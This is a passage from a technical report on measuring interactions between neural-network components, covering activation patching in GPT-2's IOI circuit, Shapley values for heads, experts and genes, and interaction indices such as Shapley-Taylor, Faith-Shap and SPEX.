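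T(u, v) = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

Rearranging it gives

Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) = [Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0)] + T(u, v)

The left side is the effect of replacing B's output after A has changed. The bracket is the effect of replacing B's output alone. If T is zero, B's score is the same after A has changed. Patching one head at a time can't measure T, because it never patches both heads together, and when the researcher changes A, B recomputes its output instead of staying at its clean value.

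The researchers tested all twelve pairs of an S-inhibition head and a name mover in GPT-2 small, on three prompts. They dropped cases where the logit difference barely moved or the run failed, which left 31. In each case, they tried 256 combinations of replacement outputs, taken from other prompts or from points on the line through the clean output and the replacement, including some beyond either end. In the median case, changing the S-inhibition head shifted the name mover's effect by 0.007 logits (root mean square over the combinations), or 2.62% of that effect's typical size. Some combinations produced much larger shifts. The largest shift within a case had a median of 17.4%, and the largest in any case was about 0.30 logits, close to the size of a typical name mover effect.

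On the same data, an additive model fitted only to single-head patches explained about 70% of the variance in the joint results. Adding interaction terms made the predictions far worse than guessing the average, because single-head patches contain too little information to estimate those terms. A researcher who has no joint measurements may therefore do better to assume additivity, even when it isn't exactly true.

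They then ran a preregistered replication on 24 new prompts, three from each of eight sentence templates. They required the typical shift to be below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the full range of the name mover's effect in at least seven templates. The shift met both limits in all eight. The first limit was easy to meet because it was more than ten times the shift they had already seen. The second was stricter, but the full range includes exaggerated replacements and was about 6.5 times the typical effect in the first experiment, so a shift of 1% of the range would be roughly 6.5% of the typical effect.

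A planned comparison with control heads was inconclusive. The researchers paired the same name movers with four early heads that have no known role in the task. Most of the resulting contrasts were too small to separate from numerical error. Only 111 of 268 exceeded ten times the error, compared with all 281 for the circuit's own pairs. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion about whether the circuit's pairs interact more than others, and they class the whole result as exploratory because their plan required every criterion to pass. Even a clear difference would have been ambiguous, because the control heads are in layers 0 to 3 and the S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8. The finding that the shifts are small doesn't depend on the controls.

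### What forcing the output leaves out

S-inhibition heads act by changing where the name movers attend, which changes what the name movers write. Fixing a name mover's output blocks this route. The test therefore measures only how the rest of the model combines two outputs that the researcher has fixed. Because the name movers are in layers 9 and 10 of a 12-layer model, little computation remains in which those outputs could interact.

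We can separate the two parts exactly. Let A recompute B as usual, and write r for the output that B then produces. The interaction between the two heads, using this report's definition, is

I(A, B) = −T(u, v) + [Y(u, r) − Y(u, 0)]

The first term is the transport contrast with its sign reversed. The bracket is the effect A has by changing what B writes, and it can be large even when T is zero.

Results for a similar pair of heads suggest that recomputation by later heads matters a great deal. In the experiments of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, where later heads could respond, ablating the S-inhibition head L8H6 halved the effect of the negative name mover L10H7. The S-inhibition heads also guide L10H7's attention to names. The comparison isn't controlled, because the downstream heads and the replacement outputs both differ, but a 50% change is hard to reconcile with 2.62% unless most of it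 comes from recomputation.

### Ablating weights in several layers

Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, measured interactions between layers with everything downstream recomputed. The method edits a component's weights so that it can no longer write certain directions into the residual stream. For edits to two layers, the interaction between them is

(both edited) − (first only) − (second only) + (neither)

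This is the same four-point formula as the transport contrast, but no output is held fixed. It also has the opposite sign to the interaction of removal effects.

Khemais tested 18 combinations of components that spanned at least two layers, using five small transformers trained on a synthetic recall task. Across 1,440 measurements, the sum of the effects of editing each layer separately differed from the joint result by a median of 0.59 logits. A cruder prediction, which subtracted what each component had written in the intact run and left out all later reactions, was off by a median of only 0.30 logits. Adding the separate effects was plausibly less accurate because it double counts paths through the later edited layers.

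The two sources of error often cancelled. In one network, Khemais edited a head in layer 1 and a head in layer 2. Measured one layer at a time, the network's reactions differed from the cruder prediction by a median of 3.85 logits, but the difference was only 0.11 when Khemais edited both heads together. A prediction can be nearly right for a joint intervention even when the network reacts strongly to each part, so one accurate total is poor evidence that the components act independently.

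Khemais also looked for interactions in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained language model, on five versions of the IOI task. Three of the resulting circuits contained both a head and an MLP, and in each of these Khemais set the two outputs to zero separately and then together. The joint effect differed from the sum by 7%, 12% and 33% of the combined size of the separate effects. Three pairs, each measured once, are little evidence of what is typical. The setup also favours interaction because the components all contribute to the same task, setting an output to zero is often a large change, and later parts of the model were not held fixed.

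Few experiments vary these conditions one at a time. In the clearest comparison so far, Vaidyanathan and colleagues varied the size of the input change by using two kinds of corrupted IOI prompt on the same model. A comparable test for recomputation would measure Y(u, r) and Y(u, 0) for the same pair of heads with the same replacements. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* already includes both kinds of run, so this test would need no new method.

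## Can a joint effect be divided fairly among the components?

If two components are perfect backups for each other, removing both changes the outcome, but removing either one alone does not. Anyone who wants a single score for each component therefore has to decide how to split the joint effect. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group earns together among its members. Researchers apply it to networks by treating the components as the members and the outcome as the earnings.

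### Averaging over every order

Let v(S) be the outcome when the researcher leaves the components in S intact and ablates all the others, minus the outcome with everything ablated. The set S is a coalition. When component i joins S, it adds v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), and this amount can differ from one coalition to the next. Shapley's solution was to average it. Start with everything ablated, restore the components one at a time in some order, and record how much i adds when its turn comes. The Shapley value φᵢ is the average of that amount over all possible orders. For n components,

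φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

summed over every coalition S that lacks i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which the members of S, and no others, come before i.

For the earlier example, y = 2 max(a, b) + c, there are six orders.

| Order of restoring | a adds | b adds | c adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| a, c, b | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 2 | 1 |
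| b, c, a | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| c, a, b | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The three values sum to 3, which is how much the model loses when the researcher removes all three components. By contrast, the separate removal effects summed to 1 and the separate restoration gains to 5. The values are also the same whether the researcher removes components or restores them, because every removal order is a restoration order in reverse.

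However, the model y = a + b + c, which has no interactions, gives the same three scores. A researcher couldn't tell from the scores alone that a and b are interchangeable in the earlier model, or that removing either one alone leaves its output unchanged.

A component's Shapley value is the average of its fitted scores from the previous section, with every removal probability from 0 to 1 weighted equally, so it doesn't depend on any one removal probability. For example, the score of a was 2p when each component had probability p of being removed, and the average of 2p is 1, which is the Shapley value of a. The same relation holds for any model.

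With only two players, the Shapley value is the average of the removal effect and the restoration gain, so a head's value is (NIE + PIE)/2 when the other player is the rest of the model. The scores that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured on the IOI task give 1.43 for the name mover L9H9 and 0.55 for the induction head L5H5. L9H9 matters mostly in the corrupted run and L5H5 only in the clean one, but the average doesn't show that difference. These values would change if all 144 heads were separate players.

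### The four axioms and the equal split

Shapley derived the rule from properties that a fair division should have. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, list four:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to the joint effect of all the components.
- Symmetry: two components that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- Dummy player: a component that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
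- Additivity: if the outcome is the sum of two other outcomes, each component's score is the sum of its scores for those two.

No other rule satisfies all four. The last axiom's name can mislead, because the axiom concerns adding outcome measures together and doesn't require the effects of components to add up. It means that a head's score for the logit difference is its score for Mary's logit minus its score for John's, and that its score for an outcome averaged over prompts is the average of its scores on the individual prompts.

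The Möbius terms from earlier in the report show why the axioms leave only one answer. By additivity, a researcher can split the joint effect into its Möbius terms and divide each term separately. The term for a set T appears only when every member of T has been removed, so its members are interchangeable and everything outside T is irrelevant to it. Symmetry, efficiency and the dummy axiom then force an equal split among the members:

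φᵢ = Σ m(T) / |T|, summed over every set T that contains i

In the example, the removal terms were 1 for c and 2 for the pair a, b, so a and b get 1 each. The restoration terms were different (2 for a, 2 for b, 1 for c and −2 for the pair), but they give a the same score, 2 − 1 = 1. When the outcome needs any two of three components, the removal terms are +1 for each pair and −2 for the trio. Each component then gets ½ + ½ − ⅔ = ⅓, although every single-component patch of that model scores zero.

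Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, worked with real data of this form. They studied how well yeast survives ultraviolet light after biologists knock out combinations of five DNA-repair genes. They had measurements for 21 of the 32 combinations and predicted the rest with a regression model, which explained 79.6% of the variance in measurements held out one at a time. After they dropped the small terms, survival came to

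RAD18 × (0.26 REV3 + 0.17 RAD24 + 0.12 ELG1 + 0.20 REV3 × RAD24 + 0.15 REV3 × ELG1 + 0.10 RAD24 × ELG1)

where each gene counts as 1 if intact and 0 if knocked out. The table compares the loss from knocking out each gene alone with its share when we split every term equally.

| Gene | Loss when knocked out alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| RAD18 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| REV3 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| RAD24 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
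| ELG1 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

The separate losses sum to 2.45 and the Shapley values to 1, apart from rounding. Although nothing survives without RAD18, the gene gets less than half of the total because it shares every term with the genes it works with.

### Patterns with the same scores

Applying the rule to the two-component patterns from earlier in the report shows how much it leaves out.

| Pattern | y | Score of a | Score of b |
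|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | a + b | 1 | 1 |
| Either suffices (OR) | max(a, b) | ½ | ½ |
| Both needed (AND) | a × b | ½ | ½ |
| Opposite effects | a − b | 1 | −1 |
| Parity (XOR) | 1 if exactly one is on | 0 | 0 |

The scores for OR and AND are identical, although losing one component preserves the effect under OR and eliminates it under AND. Under parity, both components score zero even though switching either one always changes the outcome. A zero score therefore doesn't show that a component never matters, although every component that never matters scores zero.

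Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, illustrate how the formula accounts for interactions with an example of two neurons. The network performs well when both are present or both are absent, and worse when only one is present. The formula averages over all these cases, so if the two good states are equally good, the gains and losses cancel and both neurons score zero. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can't be determined from individual contributions, and propose scoring pairs as well, which the next section covers.

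### Leave-one-out scores are usually something else

The removal effect of a single component is also called its leave-one-out score. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, offer a proof that such scores can't be Shapley values except in a degenerate case. They separate the orders in which component i comes last, which are 1/n of the total, from all the others. When i comes last, everything else is already intact, so i adds its leave-one-out score. They conclude that i's leave-one-out score and Shapley value must differ whenever its contributions in the remaining orders don't sum to zero.

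That conclusion is too strong. If effects add up, i contributes the same amount wherever it comes in the order, so the two scores are equal. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's own paper contains such a case. Attention flow treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the largest flow through the network. They prove that when all the players are in the same layer, each player's outflow is its Shapley value, because blocking one player leaves the others' outflow unchanged. Blocking only one player therefore lowers the total flow by exactly that player's Shapley value.

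The leave-one-out score of component i is m(i), and the equal-split formula gives its Shapley value as m(i) plus i's share of every interaction it takes part in. The two are equal only if those shares sum to zero. Given the interactions measured in the IOI circuit, we should expect the two values to differ for many heads.

Patching connections between components one at a time leads to the same discrepancy. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) scores whole paths through a network by accumulating gradients. In its small nonlinear example, these scores equal the paths' Shapley values, while patching paths out of the full model gives different numbers. One neuron in the example is active but makes no net contribution to the outcome, so it would seem unimportant if only neurons were scored.

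### Estimating the value

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the outcome for every subset of components, which is infeasible for a whole model, so researchers estimate them by sampling. They ablate the components one at a time in a random order and record the drop at each step. Each order gives one sample per component, and the average of a component's samples over many orders is an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value.

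Ghorbani and Zou added two shortcuts. The first is truncation, which stops once the model's performance falls below a threshold and counts the remaining contributions in that order as zero. The second is a multi-armed bandit method, which uses the results so far to decide what to sample next. Because they wanted only the k most important components, they kept a confidence interval for each score and continued sampling only components whose interval contained the current kth-highest score. On a small image classifier, the bandit method needed roughly a tenth as many samples as plain sampling, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the more precise ones.

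The intervals come from the empirical Bernstein bound. After t samples with standard deviation σ, the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

σ √(2 ln(3/δ) / t) + 3R ln(3/δ) / t

where R is the range of possible contributions. With R = 1 and δ = 0.1, the second term alone is still about 0.01 after 1,000 samples. If the outcome is accuracy, that is one percentage point, which is more than many heads contribute.

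Ghorbani and Zou used the method on Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters. They removed filters by replacing each one's output with its average. Removing the 10 highest-scoring filters cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, removing 20 cut it to 8%, and removing 30 cut it to chance level. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. About twice as many filters had to be removed to do similar damage when they were chosen by conductance, the leading gradient-based score at the time. Shapley scores also found more damaging sets of filters than leave-one-out scores did, but this comparison covered only four image classes.

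These results from 2020 show that the scores can pick out a small set of filters that the model depends on. They don't test for redundancy, since a filter with no backup would also rank high. In a side experiment more relevant to redundancy, Ghorbani and Zou trained a second copy of a face classifier with dropout, switching off half its filters at random during training. Its scores clustered closer to zero, and it withstood the loss of its top filters better than the first copy, although removing the top 30 still broke it. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' guess that GPT-2 small has backup heads because of dropout, but it comes from one pair of image models.

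### Shapley values for attention heads

In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) applied the method to the 144 attention heads of XLM-R, a multilingual language model. They trained the model on English data only, then looked for heads that interfere with other languages. They scored each head by its contribution to accuracy on 512 examples in each language and removed every head whose score was negative with high confidence.

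The main task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Removing four to nine heads raised accuracy in all 15 languages, by 1.59 percentage points on average, while removing the same number of random heads usually lowered it. One head had a positive score for Swahili and a negative score for the other 14 languages. On a second task, labelling parts of speech, removing 18 heads raised accuracy in Chinese from 50.2% to 62.6%. Removing 18 random heads also raised it, to 55.3%, so the scores account for only part of that gain.

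Held and Yang also removed heads one by one in order of score. Averaged over all stages, their ranking kept accuracy 0.6 points higher than a gradient-based ranking did. The advantage was 12.2 points with 44% of the heads left, but the gradient-based ranking was better once more than 80% had been removed. Their scores took about 100 times as much computation as the gradients.

Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, used the same estimator to ask whether related points of grammar depend on the same heads. They studied 67 grammatical constructions in BERT and RoBERTa, which have 144 heads each. For each construction, a classifier built on the model had to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair. They scored every head on each construction, then grouped the resulting lists of scores into ten clusters by similarity.

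Six of the ten clusters largely corresponded across the two models, and several grouped constructions that linguists also consider related. To test the clusters in BERT, Fekete and Bjerva ablated the top ten heads for one construction and measured accuracy on the others. In three of the six clusters, accuracy fell significantly more on constructions in the same cluster than on those outside it. Only two of 125 random clusters showed such a difference. However, the clusters are less stable than these results suggest. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, repeated clusterings of BERT's scores matched the published one at only 0.50, compared with 0.28 for random clusters. The match for RoBERTa was 0.77.

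Even a perfectly stable cluster would not show how its heads are related, because heads that form a chain and heads that replace one another can both score high on the same constructions.

### From lesion studies to language models

Neuroscientists used Shapley values on networks long before interpretability researchers did. Keinan and colleagues introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis in *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks*. The method was meant to locate functions in the brain using experiments that disable several regions at once. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* later applied it to stroke patients, with 150 brain areas as the players.

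Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared Shapley values with the effects of single lesions in a small artificial network that plays the video game Space Invaders. Silencing neuron 0 alone did almost no harm, but it had the highest Shapley value of any neuron. Cutting the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than any other single lesion, even though silencing the neuron also removes that connection.

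They traced this to a simple mechanism. Neuron 0 stands for "do nothing". One input excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Cutting the inhibitory connection makes the neuron too active, and the player freezes. Cutting the exciting input as well lets the player recover. This explains why the inhibitory connection had a strongly positive score and the exciting input had a negative one. It doesn't obviously explain the whole neuron's score, since silencing the neuron removes both the inhibition and the "do nothing" output.

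Dixit and colleagues applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer has eight small networks called experts, and the model uses two of them per token. They used 1,000 random orders to estimate scores for all 256 experts on arithmetic, language identification and capital cities, which took almost nine days on one graphics processor. Removing one expert in the first layer lowered average accuracy by 16%, while removing the other seven in that layer did little harm.

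They then tested the arithmetic scores on school maths problems. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-scoring one, and removing the top 40 brought it to zero. Dixit and colleagues suggest that redundancy may explain why losing 70 experts did so little damage. The scores can't confirm this, because they divide the joint effect of k perfect backups equally among them. Each member of a large group therefore scores close to zero, just like an expert that does nothing. It would also have been useful to compare the scores with single ablations, which would have found the dominant first-layer expert too.

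Two more recent applications ask narrower questions. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, divide a single head's contribution among its queries, keys and values. Each of the three comes from either the clean or the corrupted prompt, so there are only eight coalitions and the calculation is exact:

φ_Q = ⅓[v(Q) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(QK) − v(K)] + ⅙[v(QV) − v(V)] + ⅓[v(QKV) − v(KV)]

The outcome is how far the head's output points towards the right answer. On the IOI task, queries contribute most in the name movers, while keys contribute most in the S-inhibition heads. The name mover result fits the usual account of the circuit, in which the S-inhibition heads control where the name movers attend. But queries and keys act through their product, and the Shapley value splits that product's effect between them.

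*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scores TinyLlama's 704 attention heads by giving each head half of every pair term that includes it and ignoring terms for larger sets. The highest scores are in the middle layers. These scores don't measure how much the model's answers depend on a head, because the outcome is based on the entropy of the heads' attention patterns and no head is ablated.

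### Is a fair share an explanation?

Symmetry is a sensible requirement for dividing a bill, but it is harder to defend as a claim about how a model works. In the example of the two assassins, the dictator dies if either is present, so each assassin has a Shapley value of ½, even though B never fires.

Something similar happens in the IOI circuit. Gong and colleagues measured effects of 0.28 for the name movers, 0.30 for the backups and 1.30 for both groups together. If each group is one player and the other heads stay intact, the Shapley values are 0.64 for the name movers and 0.66 for the backups. Yet in the intact model, the name movers wrote more than four times as much towards the right answer as the backups did.

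Defenders of the method can reply that the two comparisons measure different things. The Shapley values measure how much each group can contribute across different states of damage, and by that standard the backups are as valuable as the name movers. Each value is also causal in the sense that it averages effects researchers measured by intervening. More modestly, Fakhar and Hilgetag say the values don't reveal what an element computes, and use them to decide which elements to investigate. That use seems the most defensible, provided researchers remember that an element with a low score may belong to a large redundant group.

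### Broken models and replacement values

In a random order, a component is equally likely to come at any position, so half of its contributions are measured with fewer than half of the other components working. A language model with most of its heads ablated is in a state that never occurs in normal use, and its behaviour in that state may be a poor guide to how the intact model works. Fekete and Bjerva acknowledge the related problem that setting heads to zero gives the model inputs unlike any in its training, which makes it hard to separate a head's importance from the damage done by the zeros.

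Milder replacements help with this. Ghorbani and Zou used averages, and Saurez and colleagues used activations from a real prompt, although even realistic activations can form an unrealistic combination. Another remedy is to limit sampling to lightly damaged models. Held and Yang stopped removing heads in each order once fewer than half remained. Their method pruned better than plain sampling, by 1.6 points on average, but it also used the bandit method, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the lighter damage was responsible.

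Stopping early also changes the quantity being estimated. Suppose two of 144 heads are perfect backups for each other. Over complete orders, each is removed after its backup half the time, so each gets half of their joint effect. If every order stops after 72 removals, this happens in only a quarter of a head's removals, so each gets about a quarter. The scores no longer sum to the total effect, and those of backup heads shrink the most.

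Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, removed up to four neighbouring layers at a time from Llama 3 and Mixtral models. They found that the top three layers accounted for 29% to 38% of the total score, and that removing one of these could reduce performance to random guessing. They accept that their scores are too high but say the ranking is still accurate. It may not be, because their procedure never removes two distant layers together, so if those layers back each other up, neither gets any credit for it.

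A further problem is that the scores depend on what replaces an ablated component. The axioms give a unique set of scores only for a fixed v, and v depends on the replacement value. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), which explains predictions about graphs, treats the masking rule as a modelling decision that defines the game. The results of single ablations also depend on the replacement value, so this problem is not a reason to prefer them.

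### Groups and the direction of the network

The ordinary Shapley value also depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. If the three name movers and the eight backups were perfect substitutes for one another, each head would get 1/11 of the joint effect. The name movers would get 27% in total, less than the backups, simply because there are fewer of them.

The Owen value takes groups into account by averaging only over orders in which the members of each group stay together, shuffling first the groups and then the heads within each group. Each group now comes first half the time, so the name movers get 50% between them, or about 17% each. A group's total always equals the score it would get as a single player. The method suits circuits with known roles, but the researcher has to supply the groups, and a different grouping gives different scores.

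Another complaint is that the Shapley value gives equal weight to every order in which components could be added, although a network computes its layers in a fixed sequence. Part of the answer is that this sequence already affects each coalition's outcome, since later components recompute their outputs in every run. This also limits what causal Shapley values could add. That variant, designed for input features, defines a coalition's value by setting its features and letting the others respond, whereas simpler versions only condition on what is known. Ablation experiments already intervene on the components for every coalition.

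Asymmetric Shapley values do change the weights. They give up symmetry and average only over orders that respect a chosen direction, such as restoring earlier layers first. If a is an early head and b is a later backup that can replace it, restoring a first gives it all the credit, which matches the intuition about the assassins. But if b only passes on what a wrote, restoring a adds nothing while b is still ablated, so b gets all the credit. Removing earlier layers first reverses both results, giving all the credit to b in the redundant pair and to a in the chain.

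## How are pairwise and higher-order interactions scored?

Backups can have the same Shapley values as components that contribute independently. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher needs a score for the pair as well as one for each member.

### The discrete derivative

As before, v(S) is the outcome with only the components in S intact, relative to the fully ablated model. Take two components, a and b, and a set T of other components that stay intact. The discrete derivative of the pair in the context T is

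Δ_ab(T) = v(T ∪ {a, b}) − v(T ∪ {a}) − v(T ∪ {b}) + v(T)

The discrete derivative is how much the effect of restoring a changes when b is present. It is positive if restoring both adds more than the sum of restoring each alone, and negative if they overlap. Its sign is the opposite of this report's interaction, which is measured by removing components. For the name movers and backups, the interaction was +0.72, so the discrete derivative is −0.72.

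With only two components, the pair has one context, the empty one. With n components, a pair has 2ⁿ⁻² contexts, and its derivative can differ between them. For example, in y = 6abc, the derivative of a and b is 0 when c is off and 6 when c is on. In y = 2 max(a, b) + c, it is −2 whether or not c is on.

The definition extends to a set S of any size:

Δ_S(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(T ∪ L), summed over all subsets L of S

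In the empty context, the derivative is the Möbius term of the restoration gains. An interaction index combines the derivatives from different contexts into one score, and indices differ mainly in how they weight the contexts.

### Three indices

The four Shapley axioms allow only one score for a single component but many for an interaction, so each interaction index adds or replaces a requirement.

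Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players in cooperative games*, gave up efficiency (the requirement that scores sum to the total) and added a recursive axiom. It sets the score of a and b equal to a's Shapley value in a model where b always works, minus a's Shapley value in a model where b never does. The result is the Shapley interaction index:

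φ(S) = Σ [|T|! × (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)!] × Δ_S(T)

summed over every set T that contains no member of S. The weights have a simple interpretation. Glue the members of S into one block, shuffle the block among the other components, and take the derivative in the context of whatever comes before it. In y = 6abc, the block ab comes after c in half of the orders, so its score is 6/2 = 3. The recursive axiom gives the same answer. With b always on, the model is 6ac and a's Shapley value is 3, while with b always off it is 0.

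Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, kept efficiency. The researcher first chooses k, the size of the largest set to score. Any smaller set gets its derivative in the empty context, and a set of size k gets

(k/n) × Σ Δ_S(T) / C(n − 1, |T|)

where C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of ways to choose |T| components from n − 1. This time the components are shuffled separately, and the context is whatever comes before every member of S. In y = 6abc with k = 2, c comes before both a and b in a third of the orders, so the pair's score is 6/3 = 2. Each single component scores 0, because restoring it alone does nothing.

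*Faith-Shap* also keeps efficiency, but it fits the scores by weighted regression so that, for each set S, the scores of its subsets up to size k add up as closely as possible to v(S). The regression is constrained so that all the scores sum exactly to the total.

We can solve this by hand for y = 6abc. Let s be the score of each component and p the score of each pair. The scores must add up to 6, so 3s + 3p = 6 and p = 2 − s. With one component intact, the prediction is s, and with two intact, it is 2s + p = s + 2. The real outcome is 0 in all six of these cases, which have equal weight when n = 3. The squared error is therefore 3s² + 3(s + 2)². This is smallest at s = −1, which gives p = 3.

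| Index, scoring sets of up to two | Each component | Each pair | Sum of the six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Faith-Shap | −1 | 3 | 6 |

The model contains a single three-way effect of 6, but these scores cover only single components and pairs. The Shapley interaction index counts the effect repeatedly, since its single scores sum to 6 and its pair scores add another 9. The excess grows with the number of interacting components. For a product of n components, the pair scores alone sum to n/2 times the effect, or 13 times if the effect required all 26 heads of the IOI circuit. Shapley-Taylor divides the three-way effect equally among the pairs. Faith-Shap gives the pairs more than the whole effect and offsets the excess with negative scores for the single components. Its squared error over the six partial sets is 6, compared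 with 12 for Shapley-Taylor.

The score of −1 appears because the scoring stops at pairs. It doesn't mean that a component does harm, since restoring a component never lowers y in this model. If the researcher allows sets of three, both Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give 6 to the trio and 0 to everything else.

A correction makes the Shapley interaction index's scores sum to the total too. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) uses a version that, for pairs, subtracts half of each pair's score from the score of each component in it. A component in the example then gets 2 − 3/2 − 3/2 = −1, the same as under Faith-Shap. But the two methods can differ. For y = abcd, the corrected index gives each pair 1/3 and each component −1/4, while Faith-Shap gives 0.3 and −0.2.

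### Which contexts should count?

Averaging over contexts can hide an interaction completely. Suppose again that y is 1 if at least two of three components are on. With the third component off, y is 1 only if a and b are both restored, so their derivative is +1. With the third component on, restoring either one is enough, so the derivative is −1. The Shapley interaction index averages these to 0 for every pair. Dhamdhere and colleagues use this majority function to argue against the index, since Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each single component 0.

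Faith-Shap does no better than the Shapley interaction index here. It gives each component 1/3 and each pair 0, as if the model were additive. A researcher who used either index would need the three-way score, −2, to see that the model is not additive.

Shapley-Taylor has the opposite weakness, because it scores small sets only in the empty context. *Faith-Shap* illustrates this with eleven people working on a task. One person alone achieves nothing. In a larger group, each person adds 1 to the output, but each pair subtracts p through friction. If p = 0.2, the full group's output is 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0, and every Shapley-Taylor score up to pairs is 0. If p = 0.1, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair +0.1, although each pair in a working group reduces output by 0.1. Faith-Shap gives each person about 0.95 in both cases, and gives each pair about −0.19 when p = 0.2 and about −0.09 when p = 0.1.

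This example matters for circuits because the empty context is the fully ablated model, where a head that depends on others usually does nothing when restored alone. Shapley-Taylor would give that head an individual score near zero and attribute its contribution to pairs, even if the head works almost independently once the rest of the circuit is running. Faith-Shap seems to summarise a circuit's behaviour under many kinds of damage better, but the majority example shows that even a best fit can miss the interaction a researcher is looking for.

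### Estimating the scores by sampling

Researchers have to estimate all three indices in large models, as they do Shapley values. Older methods shuffled the components and calculated derivatives along each resulting order. For the Shapley interaction index, an order gives information about a pair only if its two members are adjacent, so most orders provide none for any given pair.

*SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) rearranged the formula so that every run contributes to every score. Each outcome v(T) has a positive weight in a pair's score if T contains both members or neither, and a negative weight if it contains exactly one. The weight's size depends on how many other components are intact. One run of GPT-2 small with a random set of heads ablated therefore updates the scores of all 10,296 pairs of heads.

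The estimates are unbiased. After K sampled runs, the probability of an error larger than ε is at most σ²/(Kε²), where σ² is the variance of one weighted sample. The method works for any index that is a weighted sum of discrete derivatives.

*KernelSHAP-IQ* instead estimates the Shapley interaction index with a weighted regression. It proves that the regression gives the right answer for pairs, but only conjectures this for larger sets, with support from experiments. In tests on input features, the method was more accurate than earlier estimators. In one example, a model predicts the price of a house in San Francisco. Longitude and latitude both have positive Shapley values, but when pair scores are included, latitude's own contribution disappears and the combination of the two matters, because both are needed to locate the house.

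These methods still calculate a score for every set up to the chosen size. GPT-2 small has 487,344 trios of heads, and scoring larger sets quickly becomes impractical.

### Searching for a few large interactions

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid this list by assuming that only a few interactions matter and that each involves only a few components. They write the outcome as a sum of Fourier terms:

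v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T), summed over all sets T

Each term's sign depends on whether an even or odd number of T's members are intact. For a pair, F is a quarter of the unweighted average of the pair's discrete derivative over all contexts. That average is called the Banzhaf interaction index.

SPEX finds the large Fourier terms with carefully chosen ablations. One family of ablation patterns merges the terms into a limited number of groups, so that each measurement contains the sum of one group. If few terms are large, many groups contain only one large term. The researcher then repeats the runs with certain components switched between intact and ablated. A term changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched components, so the pattern of sign changes identifies the set. Kang and colleagues choose the switches using an error-correcting code, so the method can tolerate a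 few misleading measurements.

This still takes about 20,000 runs for 100 features and interactions among up to five of them. ProxySPEX, a later method by Butler and colleagues, needs about a tenth as many. It also assumes that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a large set matters, most of its smaller subsets matter too. The researcher ablates random subsets, fits gradient-boosted trees (a sum of many small decision trees) to the outcomes, and calculates the Fourier terms from the trees. Trees suit hierarchical interactions because they split on one component and then look for further splits within each branch.

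The assumptions suit some kinds of interaction better than others. Backups fit the hierarchy because an OR gate has Fourier terms for each member as well as for the pair, but parity doesn't fit because its only term apart from the constant is for the full set. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do poorly on sparse interactions without a hierarchy.

Long chains are also a problem, because a product of ten components spreads over 1,024 equally small Fourier terms. If each component has a 50% chance of being ablated, all ten are intact in only one run in 1,024, so a fitted model could leave out the whole chain and still predict almost every random ablation correctly.

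A 2026 follow-up, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, also fits trees but calculates the chosen index directly from them. ProxySPEX keeps only enough Fourier terms to cover 95% of their total squared size, then converts those into an index. Keeping more terms brings its scores closer to the direct method's, but the conversion then takes much more computation. The direct method improves the calculation made from the trees, but the trees must still fit the model well.

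### Results on words, sentences and image patches

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from masking parts of the input. Kang and colleagues masked words or sentences in film reviews and reading-comprehension questions, then tested how well the recovered interactions predicted a model's output on 10,000 new random masks. SPEX was about 20% more faithful than additive scores on long inputs. For one question with 128 sentences of background, the strongest three-way interaction was exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

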